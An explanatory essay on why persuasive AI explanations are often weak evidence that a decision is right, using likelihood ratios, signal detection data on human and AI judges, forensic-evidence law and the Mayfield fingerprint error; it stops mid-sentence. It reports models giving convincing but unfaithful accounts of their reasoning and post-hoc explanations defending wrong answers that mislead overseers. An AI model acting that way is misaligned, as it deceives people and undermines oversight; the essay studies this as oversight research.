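# Explanations that persuade overseers without being reliable evidence

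## What makes an explanation evidence that a decision is right

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, usually in ordinary language, of how the system reached the decision or why the decision is right. People who use or supervise AI systems read explanations when they decide whether to accept an answer, a diagnosis or a software change, and increasingly a second AI model does this reading. The *overseer* is whoever makes that choice, whether a person or a model. The worry is that a well-written explanation can make an overseer more confident in a decision even when the decision is no more likely to be right.

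Take a problem from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put it to high school graduates, most of whom knew some mathematics but not enough to solve it. It asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and offers four choices. The AI picks A, which is π²/4 − 2. Some participants also read a justification, which pairs the function at x with its mirror image at −x so that the awkward 1 + eˣ drops out, then integrates by parts twice and arrives at option A. Someone who remembers roughly what an integral is can follow this and nod along. The answer happens to be right. But flip one sign in the last integration and the same argument ends at π²/4 + 2, which is option B, and it reads just as smoothly.

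Overseers see such texts in several forms. A *reasoning trace* is what a language model writes before its final answer. The trace for this problem is long and includes apparent doubt ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a *summary* of the trace. A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the decision to account for it. In the experiment, one model solved the problems and another wrote the post-hoc explanations. The second model was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

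*Felt confidence* is how sure the participant is, after reading, that A is right. *Justified confidence* is how sure the participant should be, given how often answers backed by such evidence turn out right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the two in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation, the probability that its answer was correct. Long explanations produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones produced more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A" or "I am not sure". The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the chance that a participant had put more confidence in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, where 0.5 is guessing. The models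 (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, but human readers have presumably changed less.

### The likelihood-ratio test

An explanation is evidence that a decision is right only if explanations like it accompany right decisions more often than wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* expresses how much more often:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

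The top is the share of right decisions that come with an explanation the overseer finds convincing, and the bottom is the same share for wrong decisions. Bayes' rule then fixes how far confidence should move:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds that the decision was right, given the explanation, equal the odds before anyone read it multiplied by the ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however well written the explanation is.

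Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and 80 of them are right, so an overseer who knows only this should be 80% confident in each. Suppose also that 90% of the right decisions and 85% of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. Then 72 right decisions and 17 wrong ones have convincing explanations, and about 81% of these 89 decisions are right. A right decision is 1.06 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing explanation, so seeing such an explanation should raise the overseer's confidence by only about one percentage point.

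If only the second figure changes, from 85% to 30%, the convincing explanations accompany 72 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. The ratio is then 3, and justified confidence is 72 out of 78, or about 92%.

An overseer could read the same explanation from a system that often produces convincing explanations for wrong decisions and from one that rarely does, and feel equally sure each time. The overseer can't tell from the text which kind of system produced it. Finding out requires checking a batch of decisions for which the correct answer (the *ground truth*) is known.

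An *unconvincing* explanation is also stronger evidence of a wrong decision in the second situation than in the first. In the first, 8 right decisions and 3 wrong ones lack a convincing explanation, so a decision without one is still right 73% of the time and the overseer has little reason to reject it. In the second, 8 right decisions and 14 wrong ones lack a convincing explanation, so such a decision is right only 36% of the time and the unconvincing explanation is a serious warning.

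A model instructed to argue for an answer will do so whether the answer is right or wrong, so the existence of a post-hoc explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The explanation is evidence only if wrong answers are harder to defend well and the overseer notices the difference.

So the ratio depends on the reader as well as the text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees flawed reasoning or invented content. Fewer wrong diagnoses get past the doctor, so the denominator is smaller and the same text is better evidence for the doctor than for the layperson. The test therefore takes an explanation's content into account, which answers the objection that it treats the explanation as a mere signal. Bad explanations will convince an overseer less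 often if the overseer can check their content, which raises the ratio, and content the overseer can't check wouldn't have helped much under any test.

It is harder to decide which explanations count as "like it". A ratio measured on exam mathematics may not hold for tax law, and one model's ratio may not hold for its successor. Any figure for the ratio is therefore an estimate for some class of cases, and the overseer has to judge whether the decision at hand belongs to that class.

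### Persuasive, faithful and right

People often confuse whether an explanation is persuasive, whether it is faithful, and whether the decision is right. *Persuasiveness*, which the AI literature mostly calls plausibility, is an explanation's power to make people accept the decision. A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what produced the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can faithfully explain the reasoning behind a wrong prediction, or give a convincing explanation that leaves out what drove the prediction.

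Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is correct and the explanation is convincing, but the model did not compute the sum that way.

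Conversely, a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Suppose an adding program that never carries gets 85 for the same sum and prints its working: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5; 3 and 5 make 8. This explanation is useful because anyone who learned column addition will spot the missing 1. A faithful report of a bad step would not help the exam-takers with their integral, because they couldn't judge the step.

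Faithfulness can matter for other purposes, such as finding a bug or predicting what a model will do next, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves help with prediction on average. But faithfulness is much less reliable as a sign that a particular decision is right. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared three models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Two of them explained their wrong predictions about as faithfully as their right ones. The third, Claude 4.6, was much more faithful when it was right, but adding worked examples to its instructions nearly closed the gap.

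### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

An explanation can improve an overseer's *discrimination*, the ability to accept right decisions and reject wrong ones. It can also lower the overseer's *acceptance threshold*, so that they accept more decisions, both right and wrong. Telling these effects apart requires measuring both the share of right decisions the overseer accepts (hits) and the share of wrong decisions they accept (false acceptances, which researchers also call over-reliance when the decision came from an AI).

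*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers for 14 AI models acting as judges. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers varied only the explanation, using the same pictures, questions and proposed answers throughout. Of those answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The table shows their averages beside figures from Palod and colleagues' exam experiment.

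| Overseer | What came with the answer | Hits | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| AI judges | Post-hoc explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| AI judges | Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| People | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| People | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| People | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With the AI judges both columns rise together, by 11 to 14 points. That is what a lower threshold looks like. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, turns the two rates into separate measures of discrimination (d′) and threshold (c):

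$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false acceptances})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false acceptances})\right]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means people accept more readily. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The average change in d′ was under 0.1, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

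A lower threshold for accepting answers changes how strong a judge's verdict is as evidence. Without explanations, the AI judges accepted right answers 1.33 times as often as wrong ones. With post-hoc explanations, the ratio fell to 1.24, so acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. Rejection became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong, because only the worst answers still failed. The judges had rejected wrong answers 1.8 times as often as right ones, and with explanations this rose to 2.4 times. The judges' overall accuracy doesn't reveal these changes. It dropped by less than two points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

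People who read arguments for *and* against the AI's answer show the other pattern. Their hits were seven points higher and their false acceptances seven points lower, which is better discrimination at about the same threshold. Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces persuasive but not informative, yet in their own figures the trace raised hits by almost 15 points and left false acceptances unchanged, which looks fairly informative. It seems unwise to rely heavily on either result. Each group had only 25 people, and each person judged four wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

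Overseers' accuracy is most misleading when the AI is usually right, because an overseer who accepts every decision of a system that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time without reading any explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in telling good advice from bad.

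Explanations sometimes do help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. On questions from the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people who saw only a model's prediction with people who also saw its explanation. With the explanation, agreement with right predictions rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and recovery from wrong ones rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Whether explanations are evidence depends on the system, task and reader, so someone has to measure it in each case.

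### Why forensic science is a useful comparison

Courts had this problem long before there were language models. A forensic examiner might compare a partial fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's and tell the jury that the same finger left both. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, stresses that such a match is typically a subjective judgment, because the examiner decides which part of the mark to examine and how much agreement is enough. The jurors can't redo the comparison, so they have to decide whether to believe the witness, and they are inclined to. When one survey asked people how often examiners err, the median guesses ran from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Casework can't show whether such guesses are right, since nobody has an independent record of who left the print. For that reason, the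 President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology insisted in 2016 on testing examiners with samples of known origin.

The comparison is imperfect. A fingerprint examiner does one narrow job for years and answers questions under oath, while a language model takes on almost any task and may be replaced within months. Models are much easier to test, because an overseer can run one on thousands of problems with known answers, whereas forensic researchers have to recruit working examiners. But developers train language models partly on whether people like their responses, and Palod and colleagues suspect that this makes post-hoc explanations so satisfying to read. Human experts may also learn to please juries, but much less directly.

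The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) sets out for judges the two main rules in American law on when a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess whether scientific testimony is reliable. They can ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether it has passed peer review, what standards govern it and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in 2023, requires the side that calls the expert to show that, more likely than not, the witness is qualified and the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from a reliable method reliably applied to the case.

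"Reliable" here is close to what scientists call *validity*, the degree to which a method gives correct answers, as shown by tests on cases whose answers are known. An expert can be clear, experienced and sincere without having any such tests to support their judgment.

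## The argument over whether trust should rest on understanding or on tested accuracy

Under *Daubert* and Rule 702, a judge considers whether an expert's method works, not whether jurors can understand it. Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The opacity myth* that this standard is right and should apply to machine learning too. Others reply that a defendant deserves a model that a lawyer can read, or that an explanation is worth having only if someone can use it to check the answer. People who oversee AI systems face the same choice between requiring explanations they can understand and requiring evidence of tested accuracy.

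### Tested accuracy

Morrison and colleagues develop forensic software, such as voice-comparison systems. They were responding to an interview study whose questions described machine-learning methods as black boxes even to their developers. They call this false because developers can describe the algorithms exactly and share the data and code, whereas a human examiner's trained judgment is hard to describe or test.

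Their main argument doesn't depend on this, though. They say jurors need to know whether someone validated the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it performed well enough there, but not how it works.

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, describe such a validation for voices. Suppose the police have a threatening call from a noisy street and a recorded interview with a suspect. The expert collects street calls and interviews from known speakers and pairs calls with interviews, some from the same person and some from different people. The software gives each pair a similarity score. If 20% of the same-speaker pairs score about as high as the police recordings do, but only 0.2% of the different-speaker pairs do, then such a score is 100 times as likely if the suspect made the call as if someone else did. The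 expert sets aside some pairs to check that ratios calculated this way are reliable.

A juror can follow all of this without knowing what the neural network does with the sound. The premise is that a system with a good record on known cases will probably do well on a similar unknown one, whatever happens inside it. If a method that jurors understand makes more mistakes than the neural network, insisting on it will send some innocent people to prison.

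Durán and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the opposite premise. They accept that nobody can say what the individual parameters of a neural network represent. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People take an umbrella because of the weather forecast without understanding meteorology, and a juror can likewise believe a likelihood ratio if there are grounds for thinking the system is reliable.

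Durán and colleagues call these grounds *reliability indicators* and sort them into three types. Technical indicators are about performance and include tests of the algorithm itself, of its forensic use, and of its use under the conditions of the particular case. Scientific indicators are about whether the task makes sense (do voices carry identifying information?) and whether the work follows established methods. Societal indicators include scientific consensus and the certification of the people who run the system. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), which presented an earlier version of the theory for computer simulations, also included a history of successes and failures among the grounds for trust.

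Durán and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is not enough, citing a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to pick out criminals from ID photos. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) reports that the study used about 1,850 photos and that the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its score fell to chance, which suggested that it had originally found a real difference between criminals and non-criminals. Durán and colleagues still see no justification for believing its classifications, because no scientific theory connects facial features with crime. An explanation wouldn't help, since it would only highlight features such as the distance between the eyes.

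The example is less of a problem for Morrison and colleagues than it looks. The real difference between the two sets of photos could be related to where they came from rather than to criminality, and random labels would hide that kind of difference too. A fairer test would use photos from a single police station, of suspects whom courts later convicted or cleared. So the network may not have met the requirement that test conditions resemble real ones. The lack of a theory was a good reason to suspect the test, and raising such suspicions is probably the best use of scientific indicators.

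Societal indicators look weaker, yet Durán and colleagues expect jurors to rely on them most. A certificate is evidence of accuracy only if the certifying body tests for accuracy. Otherwise the juror is relying on reputation. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* holds the overseer to a stricter standard, under which confidence in a system is justified only if it comes from a method of assessment that tends to match confidence to actual trustworthiness. A juror who believes an accurate system because its expert speaks well would not meet this standard.

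### Models that people can inspect

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that the government should have to justify any use in a criminal case of an AI model that people can't understand. They want *interpretable* or "glass box" models, whose calculations a person can trace step by step.

One of their examples is a checklist from New Mexico for the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime before trial. It gives 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for having had another charge pending at the time of the offence, 2 for an earlier sentence of incarceration, and points for other factors, up to a total of 13. If a court had dropped the other charge but the database still listed it as pending, the defendant's lawyer could see the 3 points on the sheet and object. COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, may use up to 137 inputs, and a lawyer who sees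 only the final score cannot find such a mistake.

Such mistakes are common. Virginia's sentencing commission found that 45% of the cases it examined didn't record the defendant's gender, and 49% of drug cases didn't record the drug. Broward County, Florida, apparently spent years assessing pretrial defendants' risk with a COMPAS score meant for parole. A good validation study of the right score would not have revealed that the county was using the wrong one.

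Garrett and Rudin also think defendants have a right to contest the evidence against them, whether or not it is accurate. The US Constitution lets defendants confront witnesses, and a lawyer can't usefully cross-examine an expert about a calculation the expert can't trace. Better test results don't answer this objection, because it is about fairness.

Some of Garrett and Rudin's cases support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. After a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its DNA software, doubts about its accuracy emerged and the laboratory stopped using it. Outside analysts found significant errors in a breathalyzer's code after New Jersey's supreme court ordered its release. But Garrett and Rudin distinguish sharing a model, which they call transparency, from making it simple enough to understand. The analysts needed access to the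 code but didn't need a model that a juror could follow.

Garrett and Rudin say that simple models are generally as accurate as complex ones on data that fits in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. Researchers found that one short rule predicted rearrest within two years about as well as COMPAS. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. One proposed reason is that luck plays a large part in whether someone is rearrested. No model can predict luck, so many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

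Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks work best for images, sound and text. Researchers have built some interpretable ones, including a bird classifier that points to a woodpecker's red cap and is as accurate as opaque models. But a language model is a neural network for text, and it can't be printed on a worksheet. Its written explanations don't make it a glass box either, since Garrett and Rudin class explanations written after the fact as guesses about the model, and consider them misleading where the stakes are high. In *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), Garrett shows a photo of a husky with two heat maps, one for the label "husky" and one for the label "flute". Such maps mostly trace edges in the picture, so they often look the same whether the label is right or wrong. That would put their likelihood ratio near 1.

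The main objection to the glass box is that inspecting a model may not improve people's judgments. Garrett and Rudin admit that a judge can see how many points each factor carries without knowing how accurate the worksheet is. New Mexico's list of factors leaves out the current charge, which many judges would weigh heavily. A judge who notices this and overrides the score may be correcting an error or introducing one, and the only way to find out is to compare such decisions with what defendants went on to do. Garrett also supports testing. In his slides for *AI, Rule 702, and Criminal Justice* (2024), he calls for realistic tests of every AI system in criminal cases, run by people independent of the developer.

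### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept a single AI recommendation to the extent that it lets them verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation shows how the AI reached its answer.

In their clearest example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the overseer can either trust the AI or search the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the overseer can trace it. If the line never crosses a wall, the answer is right, regardless of how the AI found the route or how often it errs. If the line does cross a wall, that route is wrong, but there might be another one.

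Durán describes LIME, a tool that highlights the features that counted for or against a model's prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for flu and "no fatigue" as counting against it. The list tells the doctor something about the model but can't confirm flu, because a patient with a cold might also sneeze and have a headache. Occasionally the highlights reveal an error, such as when the highlighted mark in a lung-cancer prediction is outside the lung. Even then the patient may have cancer, so the doctor has to start again from the scan.

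Fok and Weld's argument has a surprising consequence for tested accuracy. Imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person accepts those and works out the rest alone:

$$0.10+0.90\times0.80=0.82$$

The overseer and the AI together do better than either would alone. An AI that is wrong nine times out of ten would fail any validation study, but it's useful here because its mistakes are easy to catch. An overseer who defers to an AI because of its record can never do better than the AI alone.

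Fok and Weld support this with a survey of 29 experimental tasks. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification, and the human-AI team failed to beat both the person and the AI working alone. In another three, the team beat both, but it also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification and the team beat both. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, so the pattern would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had done the sorting.

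The bigger limitation is that most of the decisions people worry about can't be checked the way a maze solution can. No one can use an explanation to verify that a defendant will reoffend, because that hasn't happened yet and depends partly on chance. Checking also takes knowledge, which most of the exam-takers in Palod and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### How a novice can choose between experts

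In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably believe one expert over another when they disagree on something the novice doesn't understand. An overseer who can't check the answer at all is in a similar position. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Some of these are much more reliable than others when the expert is a language model.

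Arguments lose the most value as evidence when the expert is a language model. Goldman says that a novice usually can't judge an expert's premises but can notice who is winning a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He adds that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since coached witnesses can produce them too. A language model answers almost anything quickly and smoothly, and it can come up with a rebuttal to almost any objection. Because the novice can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, having the last word is also weak evidence of expertise.

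Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of their joint opinion is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid\neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where ¬H means that the claim is false. Suppose one model endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. A second model that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently raises this to 16. But if the second model goes along with the first 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Goldman's own example is a guru whose disciples repeat whatever the guru says.

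In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. With AI models, an overseer can at least measure the last fraction by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

Goldman reduces credentials to agreement with established authorities, so their value depends on how strong the evidence is that those authorities are right. The same is true of an AI system's certificate or benchmark ranking.

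Evidence of bias still matters, though mostly for what it shows about the people who build and test the machine. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This is a good reason for Garrett's insistence on independent tests. New York's highest court has accepted DNA software as reliable even though its developer took part in many of the validation studies.

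Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can often check an expert's answer later, even if they couldn't when the expert gave it. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what, because lucky guesses are unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers. The same reasoning applies to a mechanic whose repairs keep working.

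Goldman admits that a juror can't go out and collect an expert witness's track record. An AI system is easier to test, but testing still requires questions whose answers eventually become clear to outsiders, such as whether a predicted eclipse occurred or a repair worked. A novice may never be able to tell whether a long legal analysis weighed the precedents properly, and in that case has no track record to consult.

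### Unusual cases and changed conditions

A track record is an average, so it can look good even if the system does badly on some group of cases. Suppose a face-comparison system is right every time on clear images, which make up 95% of its cases, and 60% of the time on dim images, which make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 98%. A juror who hears that figure in a case with a dim image will be far too confident in the system's answer.

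Morrison and colleagues answer this by asking for validation under the conditions of the case, but someone has to decide which conditions matter. Durán and colleagues note that if the expert overlooks one, the test will use the wrong recordings and the resulting likelihood ratio may be too high or too low. Adding conditions can also leave too little test data. There may be plenty of dim test images, but few that are also ten years old and show someone in a hat.

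Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't settle whether to act on the answer. *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence* argues against using overall accuracy as the criterion, and for looking at what is at stake for the person deciding. In the simplest version, if accepting a right answer gains G and accepting a wrong one loses L, compared with not relying on it, acceptance is worthwhile when

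$$P(\text{right})>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the loss from acting on a wrong answer is nine times the gain from acting on a right one, the answer has to be more than 90% likely to be right to be worth acting on. If the loss is 99 times the gain, as it might be with a prison sentence, the threshold rises to 99%. A system that is right 95% of the time is accurate enough for the first decision but not for the second.

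Conditions can also change after the test. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would have passed a test on photos from the same collection but failed on a new photo of a husky in snow. Inspection has an advantage here, because someone who finds out that the model relies on snow can predict the failure.

Fok and Weld accept this use of explanations. They criticize the use of explanations in single decisions, but think they may well help developers find faults and predict whether a model will work on new cases. So inspection may be more useful to the people who design the tests than to an overseer deciding whether to accept one answer. Once the testers know that the model relies on snow, they can add photos of huskies in snow to the test, and the overseer can rely on the result.

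### What would count in favour of each view

Experiments could address much of this disagreement. The case for relying on tested accuracy would be stronger if overseers who saw only validation results from closely matched conditions could tell right decisions from wrong ones as well as overseers who also saw explanations, and weaker if systems that passed such tests often did much worse in use.

To test the practical value of glass boxes, researchers could give lawyers one of two equally accurate models, only one of them interpretable, and plant errors in some of the case records. Garrett and Rudin would be right about that value if lawyers with the interpretable model found more of the errors without also overturning more correct scores. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Fok and Weld report that studies comparing interpretable models with after-the-fact explanations found no significant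 difference in people's decisions. However, those studies may not have involved planted errors, and no such result would affect the argument from fairness.

Fok and Weld predict that if a maze has three exits and the overseer must judge which is closest, drawing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because the overseer still has to find the shortest routes to the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest routes to all three will help. Equal gains from both drawings would be evidence against their view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* may already provide some. It found that explanations helped people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones on law school admission questions, but Fok and Weld's survey lists written rationales for a logical-reasoning task among the explanations that don't allow verification. Either readers can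 check such arguments better than Fok and Weld assumed, or explanations sometimes help in another way.

Researchers could test Goldman's ranking in a similar way. They would collect predictions from many models on questions that nobody can answer yet, wait for the answers, and check whether past accuracy identified the correct predictions better than credentials, agreement or the quality of the arguments did.

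## Cases in which confident explanations were accepted and proved wrong

Goldman argues that a novice should give weight to agreement between experts only if the experts are at least partly independent. In 2004, four experienced fingerprint examiners wrongly agreed that Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, had left a print on a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings. Spanish police later found the man who had left the print, so the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could check, one by one, the features the examiners had relied on.

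### The Mayfield fingerprint

The bombs killed about 200 people on March 11, 2004. Spanish police found the bag in a stolen van and sent photographs of the prints on it to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features on one print, and a computer looked for similar prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, was fourth on a list of 20 candidates from one search.

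Green decided that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger and charted 15 features that the two images seemed to share, mostly places where a ridge ends or splits in two. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, confirmed the match on March 19, and the unit's chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. The FBI later got Mayfield arrested using an affidavit that called the match a "100% identification".

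The print really belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The Inspector General compared Green's chart with Daoud's fingerprint and found no counterpart for five of its 15 features. The other ten were real, but Green had correctly told ridge endings from splits in only three of them. He had added the five false features after looking at Mayfield's print, which suggested ridge details in blurred areas. He had also reinterpreted five of the seven features he marked before the search to fit Mayfield's print better, although four of those five had been right the first time. These changes made the match look stronger but made his reading of the print less accurate.

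Even so, it is extremely unusual for two people's fingers to have ten features in a similar arrangement. The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely because it picks out the most similar prints among millions. If the right person isn't in the database, it finds the innocent people whose prints are most likely to fool an examiner. In likelihood ratio terms, the search raises the share of wrong candidates who look convincing. The same chart would have been better evidence if the police had already suspected Mayfield for another reason.

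One fingerprint examiner told the Inspector General that 25 to 30 mistaken identifications came up during the examiner's 14 years on a certification board, all but one after a computer search. This supports the warning about searches, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counted the correct identifications. *More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) studied publicly known misidentifications, which don't give an error rate either, for the same reason.

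### How the examiners explained the differences

FBI examiners had a rule against declaring a match if two prints had a single difference they couldn't explain. The rule's strictness depends on what counts as an explanation. The whole upper left part of the print from the bag looked nothing like Mayfield's. Green attributed this to a second touch, by another finger or another person. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure seemed the same on both sides, which suggests a single touch.

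Some distances between features also didn't match. Two features were 1.52 millimetres apart on the bag and 1.09 millimetres apart on Mayfield's finger. Green thought the finger had slipped or twisted. The Inspector General's consultants replied that skin doesn't stretch that much over such a short distance. Of two distances running in roughly the same direction, one was too long and the other too short.

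The Inspector General found each explanation plausible by itself but thought the match needed too many of them. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a match depends on five explanations, each with an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.8^5\approx0.33$$

An examiner who considers the differences one at a time could accept every explanation and never notice that the match has become unlikely.

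The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and specks between ridges. They counted the ones that agreed with Mayfield's print and apparently treated the rest as distortion. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", though it was missing from another print of the same finger taken on the same day. None of these details matched anything on Daoud's finger.

The FBI didn't require examiners to write down differences or their reasons for dismissing them. Green and Wieners gave their reasons in interviews after they knew about the mistake, and the Inspector General couldn't rule out that they had reconstructed some in hindsight.

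### Why the confirmations added little

Massey knew Green's verdict before he started. Wieners knew both their verdicts and admitted that this biased him. The fourth expert, Kenneth Moses, examined the prints for the court and also knew what the FBI had concluded. He noticed two prominent features in the upper left that Mayfield's prints lacked, and decided that area might belong to a different finger or another person.

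Wieners had run the unit since 2001. It had made thousands of identifications in that time, and he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 identifications are wrong. If verifiers approve all 1,000, 10 are still wrong. If they reject 8 of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 20 of the right ones, only 2 of the remaining 972 are wrong.

The absence of disputes doesn't prove that verifiers approved whatever they were given, because the casework would look the same if the first examiners had been so careful that there was almost nothing to catch.

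Several members of a panel that the FBI convened thought that knowing the first verdict had influenced the later examiners. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had left no notes and declined to be interviewed, and Moses made the same mistake although he had no reason to please the FBI. Moses still knew the FBI's answer, however, so his mistake does not rule out that influence. The ten similar features give a better reason to doubt that the procedure was the cause, because they might have misled an examiner who knew nothing of the earlier verdicts. Hiding the first verdict removes one source of shared error, but the similarity between the prints could still mislead each examiner.

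The FBI should have given more weight to disagreement. Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed things that didn't fit, but both said they had too little time to finish, and one may have mentioned concerns to Green in passing. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green had prepared his chart of 15 features for them, so they presumably disagreed knowing what the FBI thought. Two days later, the FBI laboratory still hadn't found out why they disagreed, but it told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident".

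The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, and he spent two weeks in custody. On May 19, the day Moses endorsed the match, the Spanish police announced that the print was Daoud's. The FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

### Testimony at the trials of innocent people

In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) examined forensic testimony from the trials of people later cleared by DNA tests. They found 156 such people and obtained trial transcripts for 137. They called testimony invalid if its conclusion misstated the data or had no data to support it. By this standard, prosecution experts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials (60%). The 72 experts responsible came from 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses can't account for the invalid testimony.

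The most common problem involved blood types. At Gary Dotson's rape trial in 1979, the expert said that the semen came from a man with type B blood, like Dotson, and that only 11% of white people have this type. The percentage was right, but the victim was also type B and the sample contained her fluids too. The type B substances could all have been hers, so any man could have been the source of the semen.

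Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial involved one head hair and one pubic hair. The director of Montana's crime laboratory gave a 1 in 100 chance that each would match a particular person, and multiplied:

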